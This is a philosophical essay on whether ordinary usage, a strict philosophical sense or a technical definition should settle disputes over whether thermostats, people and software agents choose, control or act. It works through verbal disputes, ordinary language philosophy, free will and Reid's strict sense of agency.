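# Ordinary or technical meaning: which should settle disputes about choice, control and agency

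## How a dispute about agency turns into a dispute about words

The words *choice*, *control* and *agency* describe how a thing comes to do what it does. Roughly, to choose is to settle on one of several options, to control something is to have power over its behavior, and an agent is anything that acts. Almost everyone can accept these loose definitions. But ordinary speakers, philosophers, engineers and lawyers have narrowed or broadened the words for their own purposes, so people who agree about everything a person or machine does can still disagree about whether it chose to.

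A thermostat is set to 20 degrees. When the room cools to 19, it closes a circuit and the furnace lights. When the room reaches 21, it opens the circuit and the furnace goes out. Ann and Ben have both read the wiring diagram, and they make the same correct predictions about what the thermostat will do at any temperature. But Ann says that it controls the temperature and that each time it switches, it chooses between heating and not heating. Ben says it does neither, because all that happens is that a strip of metal bends.

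Suppose a diner hesitates between the soup and the fish, remembers that she ate fish yesterday, and orders the soup. Ann and Ben agree on all this, and they also agree that her brain and her history made her order inevitable. Ann says the diner chose the soup. Ben says she only seemed to choose it, since she was never going to order the fish.

The last case is a software agent, a program that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. This one has a web search and a calculator. A user asks for 17 percent of a restaurant bill, and the program sends the sum to the calculator and reports the result. Ann and Ben have the complete log. Ann says the program chose the calculator, while Ben says it produced a line of text with the calculator's name in it, and reading more of the log is unlikely to change either one's mind.

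### The senses of the three words

Ann and Ben are trading on senses like these:

| Word | Sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Selection: a process ends in one of several options | The sorting machine chose the left-hand chute. |
| Choice | Considered choice: someone weighs the options and freely takes one | After a year of doubt she chose medicine. |
| Choice | Strict sense: a conscious being settles on an option, and nothing beforehand fixed which | Nothing made him stay; he chose to. |
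| Control | Engineering sense: the power to bring a system's state to a target and keep it there | The float valve controls the water level in the tank. |
| Control | Agent's sense: the power of an agent to decide, for its own reasons, whether to act | Whether to sign was under her control. |
| Agency | Producing an effect | Bleach was the whitening agent. |
| Agency | Acting on someone else's behalf | Her agent sold the house for her. |
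| Agency | Technical sense in AI: sensing one's surroundings and acting on them | The robot vacuum is an agent, since it senses dirt and steers toward it. |
| Agency | Intentional action: doing something on purpose | He broke the window on purpose, to get in. |

The thermostat selects, controls in the engineering sense and produces effects, but it has no plausible claim to considered choice or to acting on purpose. The diner weighs her options and orders on purpose, for a reason of her own, but if her brain and her history made it inevitable that she would order the soup, she makes no choice in the strict sense. The software agent is harder to classify. It plainly selects a tool, but people disagree about whether anything in it amounts to weighing options or acting on purpose, and calling it a "software agent" doesn't resolve that disagreement.

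A dictionary will not settle the dispute, because it lists several of these senses. Merriam-Webster's entry for *choose* begins with selecting "freely and after consideration", which suits Ben, and later gives simply "to make a selection", which suits Ann. Dictionary.com's entry opens with selecting from a number of possibilities and doesn't mention freedom, but it adds picking "by preference", so Ann and Ben could still disagree about whether a thermostat has preferences. Older usage is closer to Ben's. The entry for *choice* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) includes a voluntary act and a "determination of the mind", and it quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who held that there is no choice unless we might have refused what we take. That supports the strict sense to some extent, though a power to refuse is not obviously the same as an undetermined act.

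The word *control* applies more readily to a thermostat. Merriam-Webster's example sentences for it include "A thermostat controls the room's temperature." The same entry separates regulating a thing from having power over it. The American Heritage Dictionary similarly separates regulating, as valves regulate the flow of water, from having a dominating influence. Merriam-Webster has no separate definition for the sense specific to agents; the closest is "power or authority to guide or manage".

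*Agent* has the widest range of meanings. A cleansing agent counts as an agent under Merriam-Webster's definition because it produces an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sense of agency so broad that agents are virtually everywhere, but adds that philosophers usually mean something much narrower, the performance of intentional actions. In computer science, UMBC's course notes *Intelligent Agents* quote a textbook that counts a thing as an agent if we can regard it as sensing its surroundings and doing something to them. Lecture slides with the same title list thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. In that usage, Ben would be wrong to deny that the thermostat is an agent.

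### What counts as an error in a definition

Ann and Ben might try to settle their dispute by defining their terms, but there are several kinds of definition, and they go wrong in different ways.

A dictionary definition is a lexicographer's summary of how people have used a word. In *Definition*, a practical guide, Hitchcock treats it as a hypothesis that can be refuted by evidence of usage. He compares four dictionaries on "clock". One says that a clock is not designed to be carried about, which is too narrow because it excludes travel alarm clocks. Another is too broad because it also covers watches. But some apparent counterexamples only show that the word has another sense. A person who objects that sundials have no clockwork may be using "clock" to mean something with a mechanism inside. Similarly, Ben may be using a different sense of the word if he objects to the definition "to make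 a selection" because sorting machines do not deliberate.

A stipulative definition declares what a word will mean. In one contract that Hitchcock cites, the parties declared that "$" would mean the currency of the United States. Such a declaration cannot be false, but it can be unwise, and it can fail if the speaker has no right to make it. An author may decide how a word is used in her own book, but she cannot require everyone else to use it that way. Stipulation can also make a statement true without anyone learning anything about the things it describes. For example, if Ann stipulates that anything with a sensor and a switch is an agent, it follows that thermostats are agents.

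A technical sense is a meaning fixed for use in a science, an engineering field or a statute. Hitchcock's examples include the World Bank's measure of extreme poverty, which its researchers moved from $1.25 a day at 2005 prices to $1.90 at 2011 prices. They moved the line because living costs and exchange rates had changed, not because they had found the old one false. A statistician who applies the old line to new data makes an error. It is a different error to apply the technical sense outside the work it was defined for, for instance by telling a family on $2 a day that it is not really very poor.

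People who defend a strict sense usually do more than stipulate a meaning. They say that choice, literally speaking, *is* the undetermined act of a conscious being, and that all looser talk is metaphor or mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), philosophers who define words like "free" are describing a meaning the word already has, so a mismatch with existing usage counts against their definitions. The entry calls a definition extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, which is why philosophers spend so much time on imaginary cases. A defender of the strict sense may answer that he is defining the thing and not the word, as a chemist defines gold. Usage is then weaker evidence against him, but he needs some evidence about choosing itself.

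Explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term, is the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose. It respects some central uses of the old word and stipulates the rest. The encyclopedia's example comes from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. What they need from ordered pairs is one principle:

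⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨u, v⟩ if and only if x = u and y = v.

The definition meets that requirement. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which nobody meant by "pair". This is no objection, because an explication fails only when it does its job badly. So before Ben complains that an engineer's "control" leaves out everything he cares about, he has to find out whether she was describing the everyday word or replacing it.

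### Verbal disputes

The standard illustration of a dispute about words comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture that the American philosopher William James published in 1907. James returned from a walk to find his camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man on the far side circles the tree to see it, but the squirrel moves too, keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the tree, but the party was evenly split on whether he also goes round the squirrel. James told them that the answer depends on what they mean by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If they mean being in front of it, then at its right, behind it and at its left, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly toward him throughout. This satisfied most of the party, but one or two called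 it an evasion and insisted that they meant "plain honest English" *round*.

Those holdouts deserve more attention than James gave them. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers starts from a common account on which a dispute is verbal when a sentence expresses a different claim for each party, and both would accept one claim and reject the other. He calls such disputes *narrowly* verbal. But suppose both campers mean by "go round" whatever English speakers generally mean by it, and the phrase has only one meaning here. Then one camper asserts the same claim that the other denies, so their dispute is not narrowly verbal. They still agree about the man, the tree and the squirrel, and one of them is simply mistaken about English. Chalmers therefore counts a dispute as *broadly* verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some word in it means.

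Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, borrows an example from Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people are alive. A German speaker, using English but thinking of the German *Billion*, which is a million million, says that there are far fewer. He has contradicted a true statement, but the two do not disagree about the world's population. Cohnitz also objects to Chalmers's claim that every verbal dispute comes from a disagreement about meaning. The claim requires speakers to have beliefs, at least tacit ones, about what their words mean, and there is evidence that children learn to use words before they can make judgments about them. Chalmers partly anticipated this objection and offers a rougher test that does not require such beliefs. A dispute is verbal if the parties, once they agreed on the meaning of the word, would,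 if reasonable, also agree on the disputed sentence. He admits that the test has exceptions, but it works for the case of Ann, Ben and the thermostat.

On this account no sentence is verbal in itself, because the same words can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual one between another. Many disputes are also only *partly* verbal. Suppose Ann and Ben mean different things by "chose" when they discuss the software agent, and suppose they also disagree about whether the program compared its two tools before calling one. Sorting out the word would leave the question about the program standing. (Chalmers's test for such leftovers, which is to ban the disputed word and see what the parties can still disagree about, belongs with the case that nothing turns on the word.)

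A dispute can be wholly about a word and still matter. Two lawyers may agree on everything a defendant did and intended but disagree about whether it was "murder", and the answer affects how long he spends in prison. Chalmers gives other examples, including disputes about "marriage", contracts, and the Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting mere contradiction. He adds words such as "torture" and "terrorism", because applying them to an act changes how people regard it. A dispute is *merely* verbal when nothing the parties care about depends on the word. The squirrel dispute is merely verbal. Whether the thermostat dispute is too depends on what the use of "controls" affects in the context where Ann and Ben are talking.

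### Equivocation

One way to make something seem to hang on a word is to let it change sense halfway through an argument:

1. The thermostat controls the temperature.
2. Whatever controls something is answerable for it.
3. So the thermostat is answerable for the temperature.

No single sense of "control" makes both premises true. Premise 1 is true in the engineering sense but false in the agent's sense. Premise 2 is plausible only in the agent's sense. It is false in the engineering sense, since nobody holds a float valve answerable for a flood.

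Hitchcock mentions that one sign a word has two senses is that using it in both at once sounds odd, as in "John and his driving license expired last Thursday". The oddness is much weaker with "control". "The thermostat and the night manager control the temperature in here" sounds nearly normal, which may be why people slip so easily from the engineering sense to the agent's sense. It is just as easy to slip the other way. Someone who argues that a software agent controls nothing, and that what controls nothing can do no damage, uses the agent's sense in the first claim and the engineering sense in the second.

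### Free will and the five answers

Free will is the oldest dispute of this kind. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the diner's choice of soup was settled before she was born. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists hold that it cannot. An incompatibilist can still believe that people are free if he thinks determinism is false. The two camps may seem to mean different things by "free will". Chalmers imagines one party saying that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, which the diner has, and the other saying that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices, which she lacks if determinism is true. Whether the two sides disagree about more than the word depends on which philosophers are arguing. Chalmers suggests that P. F. Strawson and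 Galen Strawson may disagree about moral responsibility itself, while J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may agree about how much responsibility determinism leaves and differ only on whether to call it free will.

When a word has different senses like this, there are five views on which should govern. One is that ordinary usage should, because a word means what competent speakers mean by it. Some philosophers reply that only the strict sense is literal, so the thermostat chooses nothing, and neither does the diner if it was inevitable that she would order the soup. Many engineers and scientists favor the technical definition, as the only one exact enough to decide a case. People who think as Carnap did would first ask what the word is needed for and then pick the definition that best serves that purpose. Others would let no sense govern, because once Ann and Ben have each said what they mean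 by "chooses", they have nothing left to disagree about.

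## The case for ordinary usage

Ann and Ben both speak English, and neither invented the word "choose". If a word means what competent speakers mean by it, then a philosopher who announces that nobody ever really chooses anything has misused the word rather than discovered something about people.

This way of reasoning is known as ordinary language philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy*, the approach is usually traced to Ludwig Wittgenstein's return to Cambridge in 1929 and is associated mainly with Oxford between about 1945 and 1970. Its practitioners disagreed about how much authority everyday speech has, and the boldest claim came early.

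### Foxes, wolves and ghosts

In *Moore and Ordinary Language* (1942), Norman Malcolm defended the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, who liked to answer startling philosophical claims with everyday facts. To a philosopher who holds that nobody ever perceives a material thing, Malcolm has Moore reply that he can both see and feel this piece of chalk. Malcolm thought this was a good refutation, even though it looks like a refusal to argue. He reasoned that the philosopher and Moore agree on all the facts about the chalk and disagree only about which words to use for them, and that Moore is using the right ones.

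Malcolm holds that "ordinary language is correct language." He imagines two people who have a clear, close view of an animal and describe it in exactly the same way, except that one calls it a fox and the other a wolf. At least one of them has the wrong word. Now suppose the one who says "wolf" admits that people ordinarily call this sort of animal a fox, but still insists that it is a wolf. Malcolm finds this absurd, since there is nothing left for the man to be right about.

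Ben is in much the same position about the diner. He accepts every fact about how she came to order the soup. If he also agrees that English speakers call this choosing, on Malcolm's view he can't say that she didn't choose. He may call what she did something else, provided he warns people first.

Malcolm argues that widespread agreement makes wording correct, though it doesn't make a statement true. He is answering the objection that everyone once said the earth was flat, and everyone was wrong. His reply distinguishes being wrong about the facts from using the wrong words. People who thought they would sail off the edge had the facts wrong, but "flat" was the correct word for what they believed. The philosopher who denies that anyone sees chalk has no new facts to offer, so he is disputing only the wording.

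Ben might reply that "she chose the soup" is wrong in the same way as "the earth is flat". Speakers may say it because they believe that nothing beforehand fixed what she would order, and that belief may be false. Malcolm tries to block this kind of reply by considering how people learn words. An adult can explain "ghost" to a child in words the child already knows, so the word's existence doesn't show that ghosts exist. But Malcolm thinks that nobody could learn "to the left of" without seeing one thing to the left of another, so if people have learned it, some things really are to the left of others.

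People seem to learn the word "choose" partly from examples and partly from explanation. Children pick it up when someone holds out an apple and a banana, much as they pick up "to the left of". But adults also explain it, and they tend to say that you could have taken the other one. An incompatibilist will say that this explanation is the word's meaning, and that "choose" may, like "ghost", refer to nothing real.

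Malcolm has another argument, which counts against both Ann and Ben. He imagines a biologist who can't find a sharp line between living and lifeless things and concludes that all matter is animate. If everyone adopted this usage, "animate" would no longer contrast with anything, and people would have to coin new words for the difference between fish and rocks. Likewise, if every process that ends in one of several options is a choice, then a falling rock chooses where to land, and we need another word for what the diner does and the rock doesn't. This shows that the contrast is worth keeping, but it doesn't show which side of the line a thermostat belongs on. It also doesn't show that both sides have members, since "ghost" is a usable word even though there are no ghosts.

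Malcolm conceded that Moore's replies rarely convinced the people they were aimed at. Morris Lazerowitz, writing in the same volume, tried to explain why. Philosophers who say that time is unreal still look at their watches and apologize for being late. They already know the facts Moore cites, so Lazerowitz concluded that their beliefs must be consistent with those facts. Similarly, a determinist who says that nobody chooses will still ask the waiter for another minute to choose. This suggests that he is denying something other than what the waiter would think he is denying, though it doesn't refute him.

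### The paradigm case argument

In 1955 the British philosopher Antony Flew applied the point about learning to free will. The result became known as the paradigm case argument, a paradigm here being a clear example of the kind from which people learn a word. Turner (2013), in *(Metasemantically) Securing Free Will*, reconstructs the theory of language behind it. With the example of a man who marries under no pressure, the argument goes like this:

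1. People teach a word either by defining it in words the learner already knows or by pointing to cases.
2. Nobody can build "of his own free will" out of simpler words, so people must teach it by pointing to cases, such as a man who marries the woman he wants to marry and whom nobody has forced.
3. A word that people teach by pointing applies at least to the cases they point to.
4. Such marriages take place.
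5. So people sometimes act of their own free will.

If determinism is true, it was inevitable that the man would marry, but his is still one of the cases people pointed to as examples of acting "of one's own free will", and the phrase still applies to it. Turner extends this argument to compatibilism. On the same theory of language, competent speakers can tell just by looking whether a phrase they learned from examples applies. Nobody can tell by looking at a wedding whether determinism is true, so determinism can't make any difference to whether the groom acted of his own free will.

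The paradigm-case argument seems like a trick. Ian Hacking later parodied it (we learned "free will" from examples, the examples exist, so free will exists) and was glad that it hadn't lasted. J. W. N. Watkins had already published *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument* in 1957. If "of his own free will" means only what a guest at the wedding can observe, that the groom is smiling and nobody is threatening him, then people do act of their own free will, but no determinist ever denied it. If it means something more, for example that he could have refused with his whole past exactly as it was, then pointing at the groom doesn't show that he had this power. People once learned the word "witch" partly by having neighbors point out particular women, none of whom was a witch.

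Mark Heller offered a repair in 1996 that drops the idea that speakers can tell by looking. It draws on Hilary Putnam's example in which all the cats there have ever been turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. Putnam thought we should then say that cats are robots, not that there never were any cats, because "cat" applies to whatever those creatures are, even if nearly everything we believed about them was false. Heller suggests that "free action" may work the same way. Its meaning would depend on the underlying nature of the actions people first used it for, so if those actions were determined, free actions are determined actions. Other philosophers have objected that free actions may not form a natural kind. Cats share an anatomy and gold has its atomic number, but it isn't obvious that getting married and ordering soup share any hidden structure.

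Peter van Inwagen had raised a more damaging objection to Flew in 1983. He supposed that Martians implant a device in every human brain at birth and from then on control everything the person thinks and does. The smiling bridegrooms would all have been under Martian control, but by Flew's reasoning they would still have acted of their own free will, because they are the cases from which people learned the phrase. Yet anyone who found out about the devices would surely conclude that nobody had ever acted freely. Flew's argument therefore proves too much, and Turner cites critics who say the same of Heller's.

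Turner thinks a third version can survive this. He imagines an ideal interpreter who knows every fact about a community except what its words mean, and who assigns the words meanings that make the speakers as truthful, rational and understandable as possible. Speakers confidently call many actions free, so even if determinism is true, she has a strong reason to give "free" a meaning that covers at least some of them. Some people say that nobody is free if determinism is true. But others deny it, most speakers have never considered it, and Turner thinks confident everyday judgments should count for more than philosophical theories.

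His answer to the Martians depends on a comparison with solid objects. Most people would agree that a solid thing has no empty space inside it. Physics seems to show that bricks are mostly empty space, but nobody concludes that bricks aren't solid, because a brick still behaves almost exactly as we expect a solid thing to behave. But if we discovered that every object was a thin shell around a vacuum, and that a demon had hidden this by covering each cut with a new surface, we would say that nothing had been solid after all. So a word still applies when the facts differ a little from what speakers had in mind, but not when they differ too much. Turner thinks that Martian control is like the hollow brick and that determinism is like the empty space between particles. People developed the idea of freedom to deal with threats and manipulation, not microphysics.

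Suppose people once said confidently that whales were fish, and later said that they had been wrong. An interpreter who simply made confident statements true would count the original claim as true and the correction as a mistake. Turner's preferred solution is for the interpreter to also consider what speakers would take back if they knew more. If people would stop calling anyone free once they learned that determinism is true, his argument is in trouble. He cites surveys in which about two-thirds of respondents called people in a deterministic world free, though what such surveys measure is disputed.

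Turner claims less for his argument than Flew did for his. He says only that arguments of this kind look promising and that philosophers gave up on them too soon, not that his proves free will is safe from determinism. Proving that would require settling how words get their meanings in general. A successful version of the argument would show that *discovering* determinism to be true would give us no reason to doubt that people act freely. It wouldn't establish compatibilism, because if determinism is in fact false, the interpreter may have given "free" a meaning that excludes determined actions.

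People can also agree on what "free will" means and still disagree about blame. Chalmers, in *Eighteenth Excursus*, supposes that a compatibilist has proved that "free will" refers to the ability to do what one wants. An incompatibilist can accept this and still deny that free will, in that sense, makes anyone morally responsible. To go further, the compatibilist needs what Chalmers calls a role premise, here that free will is what moral responsibility requires. Both sides would have to accept this premise, and facts about usage support it only weakly.

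### The first word

J. L. Austin, the leading figure at Oxford in the 1950s, made a more modest case that is much harder to reject. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), he argues that our common stock of words contains the distinctions people have found worth drawing over many generations. Because these distinctions have had to survive constant use, they are likely to be more numerous, sounder and subtler than any a philosopher thinks up in an afternoon, at least in practical matters.

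He shows this with two donkeys, yours and mine, that graze in the same field. I decide to shoot mine, aim and fire, and then discover that the dead donkey is yours. Or I aim at mine, but the donkeys move as I fire and I hit yours. In each case, did I shoot your donkey by accident or by mistake? Austin leaves the answers to the reader, but the first was clearly a mistake and the second an accident. People who have never thought about the difference already know it, and it is a real difference in what went wrong.

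Austin applied the method to freedom by studying excuses. He held that "free" has no positive content. To say that someone acted freely is to say that he didn't act under duress or in any of the other ways an action can fail to be free. If that is right, the diner ordered freely because none of these conditions applied to her, and it is a mistake to look for something further in her brain that made her choice free.

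He also suggested sorting actions by the ways in which they can go wrong, an idea that is useful for machines too. A thermostat can stick or break, but nobody can threaten it, and it can't be absent-minded or tactless. The word "freely" would rule nothing out, so it makes little sense to call its switching free or unfree. The software agent is less clear-cut. If it had sent the restaurant bill to the web search, its user might well have said that it picked the wrong tool by mistake. It is harder to think of a case where she would say it used the calculator reluctantly.

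Austin admits that people use words differently, though he thinks they do so less often than it seems, because they have usually imagined slightly different situations. If two people still disagree after the case is described more fully, he wants philosophers to seize on the disagreement, since it probably shows that the two classify things differently. He considers ordinary language "the *first* word" but not the last. Its distinctions come from practical life rather than from scientific instruments such as the microscope, and some of them preserve superstition and error, so he thinks we can supplement, improve and replace it anywhere.

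Two of his cautions apply directly to Ann and Ben. First, he preferred topics that philosophers hadn't already worked over, because elsewhere even ordinary speech picks up the jargon of abandoned theories. Philosophers have worked over free will as much as almost any topic, which is one reason he wrote about excuses instead. Second, his argument from survival supports only distinctions that have been tested by long use. Speakers have had thousands of years to work out when a person chooses, but very little time to work out what to say about a program that reads a request and picks a tool. Chalmers, whose reservation is more general, agrees that old words are a good place to find important distinctions but thinks that claims made with them still need separate support.

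### Changing the subject

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson gives a different reason to start with everyday concepts. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998), he argues that someone who ignores them stops answering the question. People want to know whether anyone acts freely. A philosopher could define a free action as one that the agent would not have done if she had chosen otherwise, then point out that many such actions exist even if determinism is true. But nobody had asked about free actions as he had defined them. Jackson compares the everyday concept to a wanted poster. A bounty hunter is looking for a man, not a poster, but he has to look at the poster to know which man to bring in.

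The next job is to say what the everyday concept is. Yablo, in *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical review of the book, describes Jackson's procedure. We ask people about possible cases and look for the theory that makes best sense of their answers. For free action the theory might say that threats take freedom away, that people need it to deserve blame, and that they usually have it when they order lunch. Call the whole theory T(free). We then replace the word "free" with a variable and ask which property fits:

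An action is free if and only if it has the property x such that T(x).

Free action exists if some property of ordinary brains and bodies fits the ordinary meaning of the term, and doesn't exist if nothing comes close. Usage matters because it determines what we are looking for, but it isn't infallible, because whether we find it depends on the world. Jackson is even willing to use opinion polls, when necessary, to find out how people classify cases.

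According to Yablo, Jackson also lets us adjust an everyday concept a little if it forces unwelcome conclusions on us, which is perhaps what compatibilists do with "free". This is sensible, but it weakens the charge of changing the subject, because an engineer who defines "control" for her own purposes has also adjusted an everyday concept. Jackson can still object that she has adjusted it too much, but then he has to say how much adjustment is acceptable.

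Yablo raises a problem of his own about moral words. When two people disagree about what is right, they conclude that they mean different things by "right" only as a last resort, because they need the word to decide together how to act. They also allow that a brilliant dissenter could show that everyone has been acting unreasonably. Yablo is writing about "right" and "reasonable", but the point seems to carry over to "free", which people use largely to decide whom to blame. An incompatibilist who says we have all been wrong about who deserves blame may be mistaken, but it would be hasty to dismiss him as talking about something else.

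### What a dictionary can prove

People who appeal to ordinary usage often cite a dictionary. In *Disputing Definitions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, describes two men, Albert and Barry, arguing about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Each finds support in the same Merriam-Webster entry, Albert in a definition about pressure waves and Barry in one about the sensation of hearing. Ann and Ben had the same problem with "choose".

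Yudkowsky's explanation in *The Argument from Common Usage* is that dictionary editors are historians. He contrasts their dictionaries with the one of standard terms published by the IEEE, a professional body for engineers whose members negotiate the definitions and vote. That dictionary has whatever authority the engineers have given it. Nobody voted on "choose". (Judges consult dictionaries too, but the authority of a legal definition comes from elsewhere.)

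A dictionary is still evidence of how people use a word. If Ben claims that nobody uses "choose" without implying deliberation, the definition "to make a selection" is good evidence against him. But a dictionary can't show which sense Ann had in mind on a particular occasion, or that anything in the world fits the definition. It may also contain a false theory. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone believed the red light in the sky was the god of war, dictionaries would define "Mars" that way, and if everyone believed fire was the release of phlogiston, they would define "fire" that way.

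Malcolm could accept the examples, because people who believed in phlogiston were wrong about the facts, and he never claimed that ordinary speakers were infallible about facts. But it is hard to separate the meaning of a word from the beliefs of the people who used it. The 1913 Webster's described choice as a determination of the mind. We can't tell from the entry whether the editors were recording what the word meant or what people at the time thought happened when someone chose, and a dictionary with more examples probably wouldn't help.

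Yudkowsky concludes that common usage can't settle a factual or moral question. He does see a good practical reason to respect usage, because everyone benefits from using the same word for the same idea, whichever word it is. If Ann tells a general audience that thermostats choose, her listeners have to work out what she means. That gives her a reason to use the word as they do, but no reason to believe that thermostats and diners differ in any particular way. And once Ben knows exactly what she means, he can't accuse her of being impossible to understand.

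In *A Plea for Excuses*, Austin recommends using a dictionary to look up a number of words connected with the topic, then the words in their definitions, and so on until the same words keep coming back. Someone who started with "choose" would soon reach "prefer", "decide" and "pick". This is a good way to find distinctions one might otherwise miss, though it doesn't settle any dispute.

### Brains that decide and machines that think

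Ordinary usage seems to limit what kinds of thing can choose. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein remarks that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, or is conscious or unconscious. He doesn't mention choosing, but his followers have treated words for choosing and deciding in the same way.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used this remark to criticize neuroscientists, who often write that the brain decides, believes or interprets. Bennett and Hacker object that these words apply to whole people and animals, not to their parts. They call the error the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Their objection is about meaning rather than experimental findings. They argue that "the brain decides"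 has no clear sense, and that neither does "the brain fails to decide". On their view, the diner needed a brain to decide on the soup, but she made the decision, not her brain.

Daniel Dennett replied in an exchange published as *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). He agreed that people are different from their parts, and had himself distinguished personal from subpersonal explanations in 1969. But he argued that parts of the brain do things similar enough to guessing and deciding to justify extending those words to them. This is useful because it lets scientists explain how a person decides in terms of parts that each do something simpler. He also complained that Bennett and Hacker laid down rules for using words without investigating how people use them, and he called this naive anthropology.

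Dennett seems right that ordinary usage alone doesn't make it wrong to apply a word like "decide" to brain regions. Neuroscientists are competent speakers of English, and scientists have extended everyday words before, often with good results. But Bennett and Hacker have a point when scientists carry over the word's old implications. If a researcher says that a brain region "decided", meaning that its activity crossed a threshold, and then infers that the region had reasons, she has equivocated. And if she explains how a person decides only by saying that some part of him decides, in the full sense, she still hasn't explained how deciding works.

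The charge about parts and wholes doesn't apply directly to the software agent, because the program isn't a part of anyone. Wittgenstein's remark does apply, but it doesn't settle the case, because he doesn't say how much resemblance to a human being is enough. The program resembles one in answering requests in sentences and picking a suitable tool, but it has no face or body and doesn't eat.

Alan Turing thought usage was the wrong place to look for an answer. He began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" and observed that if the answer depended on how people commonly use "machine" and "think", one could find it with a Gallup poll. He called this absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jackson is willing to use polls, but in a somewhat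 different way from the one Turing mocked. He would ask people how they classify cases to find out what "think" means, and then examine the machine to see whether it fits.

Later in the paper, Turing predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This is a puzzle for anyone who lets usage settle disputes. If speakers change what they mean by "think", the sentence "machines think" may become true without any change in the machines. That isn't wrong in itself, but speakers would talk the same way if they had instead learned something about machines or been fooled by them.

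### The three cases

On the view that ordinary usage governs, the diner clearly chose the soup. Learning that her brain and her history made the choice inevitable doesn't change that, any more than physics stops bricks from being solid. News of Martians would change it. The thermostat is a fairly easy case too. It controls the temperature, because that is how people talk about thermostats, and Ben was wrong to deny it. But it doesn't choose to light the furnace, and someone who says it does is most likely joking or using "choose" in the bare sense of selection.

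The view is hard to apply to the software agent. People already say that a navigation app chose the back roads or that a chess program decided to give up its queen, and programmers write that a model decides which tool to call. Ann can cite all of this. But many of the same people, if asked whether the program *really* chose anything, will say that of course it didn't, it's only a program. Ben can cite that answer, which is ordinary English too. Malcolm's argument about the fox worked because both men knew what people ordinarily call that animal, but Ann and Ben have no such agreement to appeal to.

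Ben might say that talk of programs choosing is figurative, like saying that a car refuses to start. Turner's whales suggest checking whether speakers take it back when they learn how the program works. Some would, but a speaker might do so only because he believes that nothing without a soul can choose, and then his retraction is better evidence of his theory of choice than of what the word means. Others would look through the log, see that the program had two tools and used the one that suited the request, and still say that it chose the calculator. To show that they are speaking figuratively, Ben needs an account of literal choice, and he can't get one by counting how many people talk as he does.

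## The case for a strict philosophical sense

Ben needs an account of what choosing literally is, and philosophers have offered several. They agree that everyday talk about choices, causes and agents is loose, and that in a stricter sense the words apply to far fewer things, but they disagree about what the strict sense requires. Some require an act that nothing earlier made inevitable, some a person who made herself what she is, and some a mind whose thoughts mean something to it.

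### Reid on causes and agents

The classic case for a strict sense comes from the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid. In *On the Liberty of Moral Agents* (1788), he complained that ambiguous words had obscured the whole debate about free will. Strictly, he says, a cause or an agent is a being that produces a change by exerting its own power, and the only such power we can conceive of is one exerted by will and with understanding. Everything else is merely acted upon. On this view, the metal strip in the thermostat does nothing when the cooling air bends it.

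Reid had a theory of how the words became loose. Early people believed that the sun, the sea and the winds were alive, so they gave them active verbs. Their descendants learned that these things were lifeless but kept the verbs, just as astronomers still say that the sun rises. Then philosophers looking for the causes of natural events began to call anything that regularly comes before an event its cause. Reid says a sailor makes the same mistake when he learns that high tide comes so many hours after the moon crosses the meridian and thinks he has learned what causes the tides. The mistake does the sailor no harm, because he still knows when to expect high water.

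This is doubtful as history. Reid believed that all languages distinguish active from passive verbs, but linguists have since described many that have no passive. Even if he was right about the origin of the words, a word's older meaning isn't more correct than its current one. His own example from arithmetic counts against him. For the ancients a number was a collection of units, so neither one nor a half was a number, but nobody now thinks that calling a half a number is speaking loosely.

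Reid's argument doesn't depend on the history. He concedes that custom is "the arbiter of language" and that we can't blame people for using the loose sense. But he insists that acting differs from being acted upon, whatever we call them, and that people who use "agent" for both may stop noticing the difference. This is a much better claim than the stronger one that only the strict sense is literal.

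Reid also denies that philosophers invented the strict sense. He distinguishes freedom from physical confinement, freedom from legal restriction, and freedom from necessity. He points out that uneducated people have always excused themselves by pleading necessity, which in ordinary English is "I couldn't help it." He concludes that someone who acts from necessity doesn't act at all. An ancient author had said that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replies that this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's work than his existence was.

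### Chisholm's unmoved movers

Even if the diner is more than a thing acted upon, it is still not clear what she contributes. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1964) argues by elimination, using the example of a man who shoots another. If the man's beliefs and desires caused the shot, and he wasn't responsible for having them, then he was no more responsible for the shot than a weak dam is for breaking in a flood. If nothing caused the shot, it just happened, and he wasn't responsible for that either. The remaining possibility is that something other than an event caused it, and Chisholm says this can only be the man himself.

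Compatibilists answered the first step by saying that "he could have done otherwise" means only "he would have done otherwise if he had chosen to", which can be true even if determinism is. The diner would have ordered the fish if she had chosen it. Chisholm objects that this may be true even if she was unable to choose the fish, and in that case she could not have ordered it. This is a good objection, and a compatibilist who accepts it needs a better account of "could".

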